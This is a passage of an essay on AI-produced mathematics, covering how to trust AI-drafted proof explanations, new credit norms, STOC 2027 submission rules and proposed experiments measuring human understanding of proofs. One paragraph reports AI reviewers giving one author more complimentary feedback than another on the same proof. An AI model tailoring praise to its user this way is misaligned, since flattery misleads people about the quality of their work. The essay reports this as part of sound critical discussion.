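A fluent explanation may describe a different argument from the one the kernel checked, as Bastounis and colleagues found in two places in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. Readers of the Riemann guides face the same risk, because AI systems drafted much of the text. Testing the outline with a kernel reduces the risk, but a kernel can't test claims about why a step is natural or which idea matters most. An expert has to judge those claims, which takes up some of the time the explanation was supposed to save.

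AI reviewers can only partly substitute for human readers. *Even more on AI and math* reports that its author and O'Donnell each had a copy of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro criticise the new two-page proof. Both copies eventually approved the proof, but the comments to the author were more complimentary, while those to O'Donnell more often requested precision. The comments improved the proof, but neither copy could establish whether another person would find it easier to understand. Smooth writing makes this harder to judge because, as Tao warned, it can hide the difficult step.

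A more serious problem is that the optimistic case relies on experts who learned their skills by finding proofs themselves. Vassilevska Williams knew the approach to 3SUM from years of trying to make it work. *Even more on AI and math* doubts that the two-page proof would have been possible without a lot of experience proving related results, and questions whether a young researcher would put in that work if an answer were an hour away. Better explanations could let students learn faster, but if students stop struggling with problems, fewer people in twenty years may be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

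### Changing what earns credit

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT agree with Tao that explaining mathematics should earn more credit. In an essay that McBurnett describes, they predict the end of an "ownership culture" in which a theorem brings its author lasting fame. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July 2026, but says his views predate this work.

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026, grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands. Its 23 recommendations are for mathematicians, organisations and policymakers, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Tao quotes several of them: mathematicians should disclose their use of AI, make papers easier to review by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs, and make an effort to credit the earlier work behind a result, while credit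 and responsibility should stay with people. These recommendations would make papers easier to trust and trace, but they don't provide funding for anyone to spend six months explaining someone else's theorem.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further and adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Each author may submit at most five papers, and both authors and reviewers may use AI.

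The video comes close to Tao's rule that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk, but it is easier to fake, because a model can write the script and viewers can't ask a recording unexpected questions. The rules also didn't keep submissions down to their former level. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous meetings, though there might have been more without the rules.

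An easier step is to label honestly how well people understand each paper, as the preprint site Hexagon does. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, carries the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". Readers can see from such labels where an explanation is still missing, and the labels could be used to credit whoever supplies one. But they depend on contributors judging their own understanding accurately.

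### Testing whether people understand

The length of a guide and the size of an audience measure effort and interest, not whether anyone has understood a proof. If understanding is a set of abilities, as Avigad proposes, researchers can test for it directly.

The theorem about Bernoulli numbers would suit a first experiment. Researchers could give some number theorists the Lean file and others the human-written paper, then take the material away after the same amount of time. They could then ask both groups to work without AI on a proof of the version for generalised Bernoulli numbers, which Chen and colleagues mention also holds. Participants could also explain why the argument needs α to be greater than 1/2. (At exactly 1/2, the bound on the number of exceptions is about as large as the number of primes, so it proves nothing.) A third group could receive an AI-written explanation, to test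 whether a model can now do what Chen and colleagues did by hand.

Researchers could also insert a false step into an explanation and measure how many readers find it. This would expose explanations that only feel clear. Repeating the tests a month later, with a new variant, would help separate understanding from short-term memory.

Too few people have the background to take part in a large randomised experiment on the Riemann proof. Researchers could instead measure how long doctoral students in number theory need before they can prove a suitable variant, and repeat this as new expositions appear. If the time falls from several years to one, people are catching up on that proof. To test whether they are catching up with machine mathematics as a whole, researchers would have to choose the theorems at random, because volunteers tend to explain the famous ones.
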